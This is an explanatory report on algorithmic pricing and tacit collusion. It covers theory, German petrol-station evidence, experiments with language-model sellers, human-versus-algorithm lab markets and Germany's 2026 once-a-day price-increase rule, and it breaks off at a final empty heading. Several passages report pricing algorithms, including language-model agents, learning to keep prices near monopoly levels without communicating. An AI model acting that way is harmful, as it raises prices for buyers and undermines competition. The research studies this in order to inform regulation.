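Suppose shop 2's program instantly matches shop 1's price. Shop 1 now sells 12 − *p*₁ units, and its profit is highest at a price of 6. Both shops charge 6 and earn 36 each, as they would if one company owned them both. Buyers pay 50% more than the competitive price of 4. With shop 1's price at 6, shop 2 could earn 40.5 for a while by dropping its price to 4.50. The arrangement lasts only if shop 2 forgoes this gain, which is easier when its owner rarely changes the software.

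A pricing rule can raise prices even if it looks like fierce competition. Brookings' *Are online prices higher because of pricing algorithms?* describes a program that always charges $3 less than a slower rival, in a market where the competitive price is $15. If the slow seller charges $15, the program charges $12, and if the slow seller cuts its price further, the program does too. The slow seller does better by raising its price, perhaps to $20, and the program then charges $17.

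The slow seller does not even have to know that the rule exists. Brown and MacKay show that a seller can learn to charge more by experimenting with its own price and looking only at its own profit. Suppose both shops charge 6, and shop 1 tries 5. If its rival stayed at 6, shop 1 would sell 8 units instead of 6 and earn 40. But the program matches the cut, so shop 1 sells only 7 units and earns 35. Shop 1 will conclude from its own records that its customers care little about price.

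With the right pricing rule, the fast seller can earn more than its share of a cartel's profit, and buyers can be worse off than they would be under a cartel. Real sellers may be less compliant than simulated ones, so experiments with people are important.

### German petrol stations

Since 2013, German petrol stations have had to report every price change to a public authority in real time. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), Assad, Clark and colleagues used these records to study pricing software that became widely available in 2017. They could not observe which stations had bought the software, so they inferred it from changes in how stations set prices.

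*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023), a summary by two of the researchers, describes four measures used to detect algorithmic pricing: how often a station changed its price each day, how quickly it responded to competitors, and how strongly its prices responded to crude oil prices and to local weather. The researchers found the week in which each measure changed most sharply at each station, and counted the station as an adopter if at least two of these changes came within four weeks of each other. About 20 per cent of stations met this test, mostly in the summer of 2017.

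Stations that adopt software may differ from others in ways that also affect their profits. An ambitious manager, for example, might both buy the software and raise margins for other reasons. The researchers therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted, since a head office may subsidise software regardless of local conditions. They estimated from these predictions that adoption raised margins by about 15 per cent.

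In markets with only two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted, and were then almost 40 per cent higher than in markets where none did. An earlier draft, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021), reports the results for pairs of stations separately. Average margins did not change when only one of the two adopted. They rose by 3.2 cents a litre, or 38 per cent, when both did, but the rise began only about a year after the second station adopted.

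The researchers interpret the delay as a sign that the programs were learning not to compete. After both stations in a pair had adopted the programs, each was more likely to follow the other's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow an increase. A station gains very little by undercutting a neighbour that responds this way.

The data cannot confirm that explanation. Software companies reveal little about how their programs work, so the researchers could not tell whether a given station's program was learning or applying fixed rules, or whether neighbouring stations used the same product. Some stations may have changed their pricing for unrelated reasons. The results also depend on how the researchers identify adopters. In the 2021 draft, they used three signs instead of four, counted about 30 per cent of stations as adopters, and estimated that margins rose by an average of 9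 per cent instead of 15. Clark and Ershov say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by the stations' brands or the software companies.

Two programs can also keep prices high without learning to collude. In the two-shop example, if each shop's program charges 2 plus 0.6 times the other's price, both prices settle at 5. Given the rival's rule, a shop that charges *p* earns *p*(14 − 1.4*p*), which is highest at a price of 5, so neither shop gains by changing its own rule. Each earns 35 instead of 32. Brown and MacKay point out that the German results could reflect either collusion or fixed rules of this kind.

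The theory predicts that a difference in speed will raise prices, so it is harder to explain why margins did not change when only one station adopted. Public price data may have let the other station respond quickly too, or the effect may have been too small to detect. In the two-shop example, an instant response raises the average price by 4 or 5 per cent, which would be only about 0.4 cents a litre on German margins.

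Better evidence for the theory comes from another petrol market. In *Asymmetric Information Sharing in Oligopoly*, Byrne, de Roos and colleagues (2025) studied what happened when one company lost access to frequent, detailed data on its rivals' prices after an antitrust settlement. The rivals kept their access, and margins rose. The rivals' profits also increased, according to the University of Liverpool's *The unwelcome effects of limiting price information sharing among oligopoly rivals* (2026). Byrne and colleagues argue that a company that cannot follow its rivals closely is in effect committed to its own price, like the shop that reprices on Sundays.

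A regulator could instead slow all sellers down equally. Brookings suggests limiting how often firms change prices, and Germany has since limited petrol stations to one price increase a day.

### Leaders and followers among language models

A seller can also become a leader without being slow to reprice. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) set up markets in which four sellers chose new prices at the same time every round. Lee varied the language model that ran each seller, using small, cheap versions of Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and DeepSeek, set to the least reasoning each allowed. The models did not communicate. Each received the prices of the last 20 rounds, its own sales and profits, and short notes it had written to itself.

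Lee tested 11 combinations, with either four copies of one model, two copies each of two models, or one copy of each of the four models. Each combination played 20 games of 200 rounds. The competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price was 2.05. The last column of the table below shows what share of the extra profit from monopoly the sellers captured when all four ran on the same model.

| Model | Average opening price | Chance of cutting its price after a new undercut, from round 31 | Share of extra monopoly profit captured |
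|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 2.50 | 18% | 79% |
| Gemini | 3.00 | 22% | 72% |
| DeepSeek | 2.74 | 31% | 24% |
| GPT | 1.87 | 30% | −15% |

GPT's figure is negative because its sellers' prices drifted up to an average of 2.62, well above the monopoly price, and drove customers away, not because the sellers competed hard.

Gemini was the leader in the mixed markets. It started with the highest price, came down during the first 30 rounds, and then largely stopped reacting. When two Gemini sellers faced two DeepSeek sellers, Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek 1.79. The DeepSeek sellers captured 87 per cent of the extra profit that a monopoly would earn compared with competitive sellers, up from 24 per cent when they faced only each other. The Gemini sellers captured 59 per cent, less than when they faced only each other.

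In the markets with two models, DeepSeek earned more than Claude, Claude more than Gemini, and all three more than GPT. When the market had one copy of each model, Claude earned slightly more than DeepSeek. Gemini resembles the slow shop, which also charges more and earns less than its rival. But the slow shop chooses its price by predicting its rival's response. Gemini's opening price looks more like a default than a calculation, since every Gemini seller in every game opened at exactly 3.00.

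Buyers did worst when the sellers that stopped reacting had settled on a high price. On a scale where 0 is the consumer surplus under monopoly and 1 is the surplus under competition, markets with four DeepSeek sellers scored 0.76. Replacing two of them with Gemini sellers lowered the score to 0.32, and markets with Gemini and Claude sellers scored −0.01. Markets with one copy of each model scored 0.94.

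The effect of mixing any particular pair on overall profits is uncertain because each combination played only 20 games, though the differences in profit within pairs are clearer. Lee also expects the ranking to change as companies replace their models. Even then, the seller that leads a price increase may still not be the one that profits most. This complicates enforcement because an authority that looks for the seller that raised the price may find one that gained less than its followers.

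## Do human sellers weaken or strengthen the high prices that algorithms can sustain?

Human sellers usually weaken these high prices. Two well-trained pricing algorithms can keep prices in a laboratory market close to the monopoly level, and replacing one with a person lowers prices to roughly what two people would charge. With three sellers, the outcome depends on how the algorithm responds when a seller changes its price. One algorithm seems to have made a market with two people more competitive, while another made it less competitive.

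Most of these experiments used frozen algorithms, whose strategies stayed fixed while people played against them. The algorithms reacted to new prices in every round, but only the people were learning. This made the algorithms the slow learners and gave their human rivals time to work out how to cooperate with them or exploit them.

### A market with six possible prices

Werner (2025), in *Algorithmic and Human Collusion*, put people and algorithms in the same small market. Sixty simulated buyers each want one unit per round and will pay up to 4. Each seller has no costs and chooses a whole-number price from 0 to 5. The cheapest seller serves all the buyers, and sellers who tie for the lowest price share them equally. After every round there is a 95 per cent chance of another. The monopoly price is 4, and Werner takes 1 as the competitive price because everyone charging 1 is a Nash equilibrium.

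The algorithms were Q-learning programs trained against each other in simulation. Werner ran 10 million simulated markets for each market size, picked a program that earned high profits in many situations and was hard to exploit, and then turned off its learning. Werner argues that a firm would probably do the same because Q-learning is slow.

The chosen program had learned a strategy called win-stay lose-shift. It charges 4 if every seller charged 4 or every seller charged 1 in the previous round, and otherwise charges 1. Suppose the program and another seller are both charging 4, and one drops to 3 and takes all the buyers. The program charges 1 in the next round. If the other seller also charges 1, the program then goes back to 4. Two sellers that both follow this rule can therefore recover from a stray price cut after one round of low prices.

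The 313 participants played three games of 25, 17 and 11 rounds, with new human opponents each time. They knew which sellers were algorithms, but not how the algorithms worked. Each algorithm's profits went to a participant who made no decisions, so anyone who undercut an algorithm took money from a person. The table shows the average market price, meaning the lowest price on offer.

| Algorithms in the market | Two sellers | Three sellers |
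|---|---|---|
| None | 2.48 | 1.86 |
| One | 2.61 | 1.32 |
| Two | 3.97 | 2.48 |
| Three | – | 2.26 |

With two sellers, having one algorithm made no significant difference to the price, but two algorithms charged almost the full monopoly price. Margins at pairs of German petrol stations followed the same pattern.

People learned to charge more as they played, which these averages don't show. Two people charged an average of 2.14 in their first game and 2.84 in their third. With three people, the average rose from 1.57 to 2.40, which was about as much as three algorithms charged. Replacing three people with algorithms would therefore have raised prices if the people were beginners, but not if they were experienced.

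Algorithms are not always better than people at keeping prices high, even with only two players. *Algorithmic Cooperation* (Kasberger, Martin and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of people with pairs of Q-learning programs in twelve versions of the prisoner's dilemma. People cooperated more than programs with standard settings in all twelve versions, and significantly more in eight. Programs that experimented more did better than people only when the rewards for cooperation were very high and future rounds mattered a lot.

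### Learning to play against a fixed rule

A person who works out Werner's algorithm can cooperate with it by always charging 4. The person can also exploit it, charging 3 when the algorithm is about to charge 4, then charging 1 alongside it so that it returns to 4, and repeating the cycle. The average profit per round follows from the rules of the market:

| Person's strategy | Against one algorithm | Against two algorithms |
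|---|---|---|
| Always charge 4 | 120 | 80 |
| Alternate between 3 and 1 | 105 | 100 |
| Always charge 1 | 45 | 40 |

A person facing one algorithm earns the most by cooperating, but a person facing two gets only a third of the monopoly profit that way and earns more by exploiting them. People responded only weakly to this difference. Werner estimated that, in the last game, 61 per cent of those facing one algorithm cooperated and 29 per cent exploited it, compared with 48 per cent and 29 per cent of those facing two.

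In markets with one person and two programs, Werner tested algorithms that nobody can exploit. They responded to a price cut with longer and more complicated sequences of low prices than win-stay lose-shift did, and the person's best response was to cooperate with them. Market prices were nevertheless lower than with win-stay lose-shift, probably because people found the more complex strategies harder to understand.

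### One algorithm among three sellers

When one algorithm joined two people in Werner's market, the average price was 1.32, compared with 1.86 for three people. The evidence for this drop is only moderate. With seven independent groups in each condition, a gap this large would arise about 7 per cent of the time if the algorithm made no difference.

Prices might fall because of the algorithm's rule. After a price cut, it charges 1 until all three sellers have charged 1 in the same round. If one of the people charges 4 to try to raise the market price, the three prices are not all 1, so the algorithm charges 1 again and the market price stays at 1 or below. To bring prices back up, both people have to charge 1 in the same round and then both charge 4 in the next. They could not talk to each other, and most pairs never managed it.

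Normann and Sternberg (2021), in *Human-Algorithm Interaction*, found that prices were higher when one of the three sellers was an algorithm. Sellers could charge only 100 or 60, and the algorithm followed a version of tit-for-tat. It started with the high price, then chose it every time if both rivals had done so in the previous round, half the time if one had, and never if neither had. The 309 participants played three games of 20 to 24 rounds.

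Some participants did not know whether an algorithm was present. In their third game, sellers chose the high price 51 per cent of the time in markets with an algorithm and 22 per cent of the time in markets without one (excluding the first five rounds and the last few). The first figure includes the algorithm's own choices, but the high price was still more common in markets with an algorithm when those choices were excluded.

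The participant whose firm used the algorithm earned less than the two rivals. In this market, a seller who charges the high price earns nothing if anyone else charges the low one. The algorithm always charged the high price in the first round, and often did so again when only one rival had charged it. This helped to raise prices, but the rivals gained more. Each firm would therefore prefer a competitor to adopt the algorithm first.

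The two algorithms respond very differently to a rival who tries to raise the price. The table shows what each would do in a market with only a high and a low price.

| Rivals' prices in the previous round | Tit-for-tat | Win-stay lose-shift |
|---|---|---|
| Both high | High | High if its own price was high, otherwise low |
| One high, one low | High half the time | Low |
| Both low | Low | High if its own price was low, otherwise low |

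One person acting alone can bring the tit-for-tat algorithm back to the high price half the time, but the same attempt keeps the win-stay lose-shift algorithm at the low price.

The markets differed in other ways too. Normann and Sternberg's sellers had only two prices to choose from, so it was obvious which one to coordinate on, while Werner's had six. Undercutting was also more tempting in Werner's market. A seller who undercut two rivals at the monopoly price could earn 2.25 times as much there (180 instead of 80), but only 1.8 times as much in Normann and Sternberg's market (1,440 instead of 800). Neither experiment varied these features one at a time, so it isn't clear which mattered most.

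The evidence that the two studies disagree is also weaker than it first appears. Werner's participants always knew which sellers were algorithms. When Normann and Sternberg told participants whether an algorithm was present, sellers in the third game chose the high price 38 per cent of the time with the algorithm and 28 per cent without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. However, knowing about the algorithm had no significant effect of its own, so this knowledge probably does not explain why the studies disagree.

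In a third experiment, people and reinforcement learning algorithms competed in near real time. *Competition Between Human and Artificial Intelligence in Digital Markets* (Schauer and Schnurr, 2022) reports preliminary findings that these mixed markets reached some tacit collusion, meaning that sellers kept prices up without an agreement, but less than markets with only people or only algorithms. This is closer to Werner's result for one algorithm among three sellers than to Normann and Sternberg's.

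### When people decide whether to use the algorithm

In those experiments, the researchers decided which sellers would be algorithms. A real firm chooses for itself, and its managers may keep control of the final price. Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025), in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, gave 300 participants this choice in a two-seller market, using the same prices and the same frozen algorithm as Werner. Each person played five games under one of three treatments:

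- In the baseline, people set all prices themselves.
- With outsourcing, they could hand over their pricing to the algorithm for a whole game.
- With recommendations, they could have the algorithm suggest a price each round, which they were free to override.

Everyone first practised against the algorithm for 15 rounds. Those who could use it also saw how much its users had earned in Werner's experiment. Between 45 and 86 per cent of them chose to use it, depending on the treatment and the game. On average, 82 per cent chose it when they could override it and 53 per cent when they could not.

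Outsourcing pricing to a collusive algorithm raised prices at first. In the first game, the average market price was about 3.16 with outsourcing, compared with 2.52 in the baseline, where people had no access to the algorithm. By the fifth game, the baseline price had risen to 3.12, higher than the price with outsourcing (2.72) or recommendations (2.22).

Undercutting explains much of the fall with outsourcing. When both sellers used the algorithm, each earned 120 per round. When only one did, that seller averaged 57 and the human rival 95, and when neither did, each averaged 50. Using the algorithm therefore paid better on average, whatever the other seller did, yet fewer people used it as the games went on.

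Some users of the algorithm earned far less than the average. In 35 per cent of the markets with one algorithm and one person, the person repeatedly undercut the algorithm, alternating between a lower price and 1. The algorithm's user earned only 21 per round in these markets, compared with 90 in the other mixed markets. Users who had this experience had good reason to set prices by hand next time.

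The undercutters also earned less than they could have. A person who alternates perfectly between prices of 3 and 1 earns 105 and leaves the algorithm's user with 15, when each could have earned 120. Normann and colleagues attribute the undercutting to a wish to do better than the opponent, since the participants had already practised against the algorithm. That is plausible, but the experiment did not test the motive separately, and some people may have overestimated what undercutting would earn.

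Markets where both people declined the algorithm also had lower prices than the baseline, even in the first game. The people who declined it may have been more competitive to begin with. Some of them also seem to have started each game by testing whether their rival was using the algorithm, which could prevent cooperation.

When the algorithm recommended prices, people undermined cooperation by charging both less and more than it suggested. When it suggested 4, people followed it between 50 and 79 per cent of the time, depending on the game, and those who went lower charged 2.2 less on average. When it suggested 1, between 32 and 43 per cent charged more. The algorithm suggested 4 again only after both sellers had charged 1, so charging more delayed the return to high prices, though sellers may have seen it as a way to restore cooperation. Low suggestions lasted 1.9 rounds on average, and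 3.1 when only one seller was using the algorithm. In one market they lasted 21 rounds.

People can override pricing algorithms in real companies too. At the online retailer Zalando, algorithms price the vast majority of products, but managers monitor them and can step in, according to Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues.

### When every seller gets the same advice

An algorithm can also advise all the sellers in a market at once. Airbnb, for instance, suggests prices to its hosts. US authorities investigated New Jersey hotels that all used the same recommendation software. The hotels argued that they were free to ignore its advice, and the authorities replied that even non-binding recommendations can help firms collude.

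*Algorithmic price recommendations and collusion* (Hunold and Werner, 2025) tested this with 162 people in markets of three sellers and 30 simulated buyers. Prices ran from 1, the competitive level, to 10, the monopoly level. A third of the participants received no price suggestions. The others received suggestions from one of two fixed algorithms, and all three sellers in a market saw the same suggestion.

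Both algorithms began by recommending 10. If any seller charged less, the harsh algorithm recommended 1 for three rounds and then returned to 10. The soft algorithm recommended the lowest price from the previous round, and returned to 10 once all three sellers had charged the same price. The researchers designed the soft version because people in earlier experiments had seldom responded to a price cut as severely as theory recommends.

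Soft advice made undercutting very profitable. If everyone follows the advice, each seller earns 100 per round at a price of 10. A seller who cuts to 9 earns 270 that round and 90 in the next, when all three charge 9. The price then goes back to 10. With the harsh advice, the same cut earns 270 that round and 10 in each of the next three, for a total of 300 over four rounds instead of 400.

Prices were significantly lower with the soft advice than with none. The harsh advice left the average roughly unchanged but made prices vary more between groups. Without advice, average prices ranged from 2.62 to 4.94 across the six groups of participants, while with harsh advice they ranged from 1.45 to 7.96. Advice may have helped some groups to collude, which gives the authorities' concern some support, but it did not raise prices on average.

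People followed the advice only partly, much as in the delegation experiment. When advised to charge 10, they charged 3.55 less on average, and when advised to charge a lower price, they charged 1.77 more. Harsh advice tended to reduce prices in groups whose members said they were reluctant to punish unfair behaviour. This kind of collusion depends on sellers being willing to charge very little for a while, and an algorithm that only makes suggestions cannot force them to.

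### How much difference one person could make in theory

Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan (2025), in *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems*, worked out how high prices can stay when a person replaces one of *N* pricing agents. As in the laboratory markets, the cheapest seller takes all the customers. Prices run from 0, the competitive level, to 1, the monopoly level. The agents' strategies form a Nash equilibrium, and the remaining agents keep theirs after the person arrives. The person is a no-regret learner, which means that in the long run no fixed price would have earned them much more than the prices they chose.

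Suppose ten agents charge 1 and share the market, so that each earns 0.1 per round. Because the agents are in equilibrium, a person who takes over from one of them cannot earn more than 0.1 either. This limits what the other nine can charge. If their lowest price were above 0.5 in more than a fifth of rounds, a fixed price of 0.5 would earn the person more than 0.1. The same reasoning applies at every price *p*, so the rivals' lowest price can be above *p* in at most 0.1/*p* of rounds. Writing *c* for the most the person can earn, the average market price is at most

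$$\int_0^1 \min\left(1, \frac{c}{p}\right)dp = c\left(1 + \ln\frac{1}{c}\right)$$

With *c* = 1/*N*, this becomes (1 + ln *N*)/*N*, or 0.33 for ten sellers. One person can therefore cut the price by two-thirds. The ceiling falls as the number of sellers grows, to about 0.06 with 100 sellers.

The ceiling of 0.33 applies when the person replaces an agent that earned no more than an equal share of the profit. Collina and colleagues extend the result to any seller who earned no more than the median, but then the formula holds only up to a constant factor. In a market of ten, such a seller might have earned up to 0.2, and the same calculation then gives a ceiling of 0.52. The paper's own proof uses looser approximations and gives 0.86. If the person replaces the most profitable seller, there may be no useful ceiling, because the other agents may already have been letting that seller undercut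 them and may continue to.

Several people lower the price further, whichever sellers they replace and whatever the remaining agents do. If *D* is the average market price, all the sellers together earn *D* per round, so at least one of *M* people earns no more than *D*/*M*. Putting this in place of *c* gives

$$D \le \frac{D}{M}\left(1 + \ln\frac{M}{D}\right), \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad D \le \frac{M}{e^{M-1}}$$

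The ceiling is 0.74 with two people, 0.41 with three and 0.09 with five.

The main weakness is the assumption that people are no-regret learners. In Werner's two-seller market, a person who always charged 4 alongside the algorithm earned 120 per round. A fixed price of 3 would have earned 180 if the algorithm had kept charging 4. Regret is calculated with the algorithm's prices held fixed, so this person's regret was 60 per round. The 61 per cent who cooperated were therefore not no-regret learners, and they were the ones who kept prices high. Those who alternated between 3 and 1 fit the assumption better, since no fixed price would have earned them more.

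The theory also describes long-run averages, while Werner's longest game lasted 25 rounds. With so few sellers, the theory's ceilings are loose: 0.85 for two sellers and 0.70 for three, even when the person replaces an agent that earned no more than an equal share. The theory is more informative about an online marketplace where many sellers offer the same product.

Prices can also stay high if the agents notice that a person has taken over and choose new strategies. Collina and colleagues show that the agents can then keep charging 1 and retaliate only against each other, ignoring the person's prices. The person charges just under 1 and wins every sale, so the market price stays near the monopoly level however many sellers there are. The agents earn nothing in this equilibrium, but markets with at least four sellers have other high-price equilibria in which the agents keep a share of the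 profit.

The frozen algorithms in the laboratory could not change strategy in this way. Collina and colleagues suggest that agents built on language models may become able to, since they can already take past prices into account. Human sellers would then face rivals that were also learning about them, and might find it much harder to bring prices down.

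## What happened when Germany let petrol stations raise prices only once a day?

Since 1 April 2026, petrol stations in Germany have been allowed to raise their prices only once a day, and not before noon, but they can cut them as often as they like. The rule applies whether software or a manager sets the price, so it is a rare test of limiting update frequency for everyone at once. Margins on petrol rose within days. Drivers found it easier to tell when fuel would be cheap, but fuel was probably no cheaper overall.

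### What the law says and why Germany passed it

The law covers station operators who set their own prices and companies that set prices for stations. The official text, Bundesgesetzblatt's *Gesetz zur Einführung eines Gesetzes zur Anpassung von Kraftstoffpreisen* (2026), allows fines of up to €100,000, even for careless breaches. The public authority that already collects every price change passes suspected breaches to the federal states, which enforce the rule.

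Parliament acted because the war in Iran had pushed up oil prices, but drivers had been complaining for years. Many had chosen a station on a price-comparison app and found a different price when they arrived, according to the Bundestag's draft law, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Einführung eines Gesetzes zur Anpassung von Kraftstoffpreisen* (2026). By then, stations were changing prices more than 20 times a day, Jung, Schildknecht and colleagues (2026) report in *Predictable Prices, Higher Margins?* Prices rose sharply and then gradually fell seven or eight times a day.

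The draft law was meant to help customers, the slow participants in this market, and its stated aims do not mention AI or pricing algorithms. Under the rule, a driver who sees a price on an app at 9 a.m. will pay that price or less at 11, because the station cannot raise it before noon. The law also strengthened the competition authority's powers, and its drafters expected it to hold prices down.

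### What happened to margins

Jung and colleagues compared prices at about 15,000 stations in the two weeks before and after the rule began. They calculated the margin by subtracting taxes, fees and the wholesale price in the Amsterdam–Rotterdam–Antwerp region from the pump price. The margin on petrol rose by 5 to 6 cents a litre. The increase peaked at about 8 cents in the first week, which included Easter, and then settled just below 6.

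They found no significant effect for diesel, but they could not rule one out because diesel margins had been swinging widely before the rule. With all controls, their estimate is a rise of 2.3 cents, give or take about 5, so the true effect could be a small fall or a rise larger than the one for petrol.

The rule reached every station on the same day, so there were no German stations to serve as a control group. The researchers extended the trend from late March and treated the break on 1 April as the rule's effect. This is risky in a wartime oil market. Pump prices usually rise quickly when oil becomes more expensive and fall slowly when it becomes cheaper, so a drop in wholesale prices in April would have widened margins for a while even without the rule. The researchers averaged wholesale prices over three days to allow for delays, but pump prices may take longer to fall.

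A separate study, *Bayesian Causal Estimation of Germany's Recent Fuel Price Policy*, used a statistical model to estimate what prices would have been without the rule. It found that the rule raised petrol prices by nearly 5 cents a litre and had no discernible effect on diesel. Jung and colleagues measured margins before tax, so their 5.7-cent rise for petrol becomes 6.8 cents at the pump with value-added tax of 19 per cent, which slightly widens the gap between the two estimates. Still, the two studies used different methods and found a rise of similar size for petrol and no clear effect for diesel. Both cover the same turbulent weeks, so a single shock could have biased both estimates.

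The government's first evaluation did not find the hoped-for savings either. Stations were down to six or seven price changes a day, and prices were steadier but probably no lower, according to Autohaus' *12-Uhr-Regel*.

### Why a station starts high and cuts cautiously

A station that sets its price too high at noon can lower it at one o'clock, but a station that sets it too low has to wait until the next day to raise it. The motoring club ADAC calls the result a risk surcharge, which oil companies add at noon and remove only slowly, according to heise's *ADAC: Austria model makes refueling more expensive*.

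Suppose a station's most profitable price is 180 cents for the first half of the day that starts at noon. For the second half, it is equally likely to be 176 or 184, depending on news that has yet to arrive. Suppose also that the loss from charging the wrong price grows with the square of the error. With free pricing, the station would charge 180 and then move to 176 or 184. Under the noon rule, it chooses its starting price *p* to minimise

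$$(p-180)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(184-p)^2$$

The station's best starting price is about 181.3 cents. If the news is bad, it cuts to 176, and otherwise it stays at 181.3. It charges 1.3 cents more than before in the first half of the day and 1.3 cents less, on average, in the second, so the average over the whole day is still 180. Uncertainty can explain why stations start high, but in this example it does not explain why average margins rose.

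Competition between stations offers a better explanation. Take the two shops from the earlier pricing example, which earn 36 a day each if both charge 6. A shop that cuts to 4.50 earns at a rate of 40.5 a day until its rival matches the cut, and 33.75 a day from then on. Suppose neither can raise its price until the next noon, when both go back to 6. If *R* is the time left until noon and *d* is the time the rival takes to respond, the cut pays only if

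$$4.5\,d > 2.25\,(R-d), \qquad \text{or} \qquad d > \frac{R}{3}$$

At 1 p.m., 23 hours before the shops can next raise prices, cutting a price is worthwhile only if the rival takes more than 7 hours and 40 minutes to respond. At 10 a.m. the next day, a 40-minute delay is enough. The shops therefore have most reason to keep prices high in the afternoon and compete in the last hours before noon, which is roughly what German stations did.

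Before the reform, prices jumped about every three hours, so a station that started a price war could expect it to end soon. A cut made just after a jump was profitable if the rival took more than an hour to respond. Once stations could raise prices only at noon, the same cut became much riskier because the low prices that followed lasted longer.

The noon rule also makes it easier for stations to charge more. Previously, the first station to raise its price lost customers until its neighbours followed. Now every station knows when the others will raise theirs.

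Reaction speed still matters because the rule does not limit price cuts. A fast seller loses its advantage in raising prices but can still respond immediately to a rival's cut, which discourages rivals from undercutting it. Undercutting a station whose manager checks prices only once a day can still be profitable for much of the day.

### What drivers gained from predictable prices

ADAC examined more than 14,000 stations in the first two and a half weeks of April. At noon, E10 petrol jumped by just over 9 cents a litre on average, and diesel by 10.5 cents. Prices fell slowly until early evening, then stayed close to the daily average until the next morning. From about 10 a.m. fuel was around 2 cents cheaper than the average, and just before noon it was 2.7 cents cheaper.

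Defenders of the rule can point to how simple this pattern is. Jung and colleagues found that the seven or eight daily peaks had become one, so drivers no longer had to guess when the next low point would come. In September, ntv's *Wird die 12-Uhr-Regel an Tankstellen wieder abgeschafft?* (2026) also noted that it was now clear when to fill up, although the hoped-for lower prices had not come. ADAC disagrees that prices became more predictable. Its own figures show a regular daily pattern, but with a shorter cheap period than before the reform, when drivers could usually find several hours of below-average prices in the evening.

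Predictable prices were probably not worth the extra money petrol buyers paid. If the rule raised the average pump price by 5 to 7 cents, a driver who always filled up just before noon, when petrol was 2.7 cents below the average, still paid 2 to 4 cents more than the average price without the rule. Drivers who could not choose when to fill up, such as those on long journeys, paid more. These comparisons do not show what the average driver paid, because the price records do not include how many litres stations sold at each hour.

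Drivers learned the rule quickly. When ADAC surveyed them, 95 per cent already knew about it, but 42 per cent were disappointed with the result and only 21 per cent approved.

### Breaches and complaints from independent stations

Authorities in the state of Saxony-Anhalt had recorded about 10,000 deviations from the rule by mid-July, and 151 of the state's 450 stations had deviated in April alone, according to Mittelstand Cafe's *12-Uhr-Regel an Tankstellen in Sachsen-Anhalt massenhaft verletzt* (2026). The total through mid-July averages roughly one deviation per station every five days. A deviation is not necessarily an attempt to cheat, and one mistake may count several times if it affects several fuels.

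Independent stations also reported deviations and problems in applying the rule, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Freie Tankstellen fordern Ende der 12-Uhr-Regel* (2026). Just over two-thirds of those surveyed by their association, bft, wanted to abolish the rule completely, the news agency dpa-AFX reported.

A station that sets its prices by hand may find a fixed deadline harder to meet than one that uses software, which can make the change on time every day. On a strict reading of the law, a manager who is serving a customer at noon and remembers at 12.20 has to wait until the next day to raise the price. Until then, the station sells at the old price while its neighbours charge perhaps 9 cents more. The draft law nevertheless assumed that the rule would cost businesses nothing to follow.

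The complaints are surprising because independent stations appear to have raised their margins the most. Jung and colleagues found that petrol margins rose by 6.5 to 7 cents at brands with fewer than 50 stations, and by about 0.8 cents less at brands with 400 or more. They suggest that large brands raised margins less because they feared attention from regulators, while small ones felt freer to test higher prices.

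The independents may also not have kept all the extra money. The researchers calculated margins using a regional wholesale price, not what each station paid for its fuel. If refiners charged independent stations more in April, the increase would look like a higher margin. This is at least plausible, since the draft law mentions excessive wholesale prices for independent stations as a concern.

### Would it help to limit price cuts too?

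The economist Alexander MacKay, who also worked on the study of five online retailers, and the legal scholar Samuel Weinstein have proposed limiting how often firms may change their prices. They worry that pricing software can raise prices even if sellers do not collude, and that antitrust law offers little protection against this. A limit on all price changes would remove the advantage of responding faster than a rival.

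Germany's rule is only a partial test of this proposal because it restricts price increases but not cuts. If the two shops could both change their prices only at noon, a shop that cut from 6 to 4.50 would earn 40.5 for the whole day, because its rival could not respond until the next noon. Undercutting would therefore be much more attractive than under the German rule. But a station that had set its price too high could not correct it that day.

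Since 2001, Western Australia has required petrol stations to set their prices once a day, all at the same time. Research on that scheme mostly points to higher prices and tacit collusion, according to Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos (2026) in *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating*. Limiting price cuts as well as increases therefore does not guarantee lower prices, perhaps because sellers who compete every day can still learn to follow one another's prices.

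Germany took its rule from Austria, which has limited price increases since 2009, though Jung and colleagues date the regulation Germany copied to 2011. They call the Austrian evidence inconclusive, citing Fasoula and Schweikert (2020) and Becker, Pfeifer and Schweikert (2021), whose work shows no clear effect on average prices, and Obradovits (2014), who argued that the regulation could end up hurting consumers. Austria also publishes the prices of only the cheaper half of its stations, which gives each station a reason to undercut its neighbours to get onto the list. Germany publishes every station's prices, so its stations lack this extra incentive to compete.

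### Does a common deadline help algorithms collude?

Conjeaud and colleagues simulated two sellers whose Q-learning programs set prices, and varied how often the programs updated at the same moment. The programs generally colluded less when their updates were less synchronised. A noon deadline synchronises price increases, so it might increase collusion.

The strength of the effect depended on what the programs knew about each other:

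| What each program knew about its rival | Result when the two updated independently |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Profits close to the competitive level |
| The rival's average price since its own last update | Little collusion |
| The rival's current price | Strong collusion |

Programs that had no information about their rivals needed to update at the same time to return to high prices. When both had charged a low price for a while, their estimates of its value fell, and both tried a high price at about the same time and found that it paid well. If only one program updated, it raised its price alone and lost customers to its rival, so the two never got back to high prices. In one run, the researchers switched from synchronised to independent updates halfway through, and the periods of cooperation disappeared.

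German stations resemble the programs in the last row of the table because their current prices are public. Those programs colluded even without a common deadline, so the noon rule may have given the stations little extra help in colluding. Unlike under the German rule, price cuts and increases in the simulation happened at the same update times.

Q-learning can't explain the speed of the German price rise either, because it would take many years at a petrol station's pace, whereas margins rose in the first week. It is more likely that people understood the new law and so chose higher noon prices or rewrote the rules their software follows.

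Based on the simulation, Conjeaud and colleagues recommend a different way to limit collusion, in which platforms give pricing programs averages over time instead of rivals' current prices. This would be difficult for petrol, because drivers need current prices to find a cheap station, and a competitor's software can usually read whatever an app shows drivers.

### The rule in December 2026

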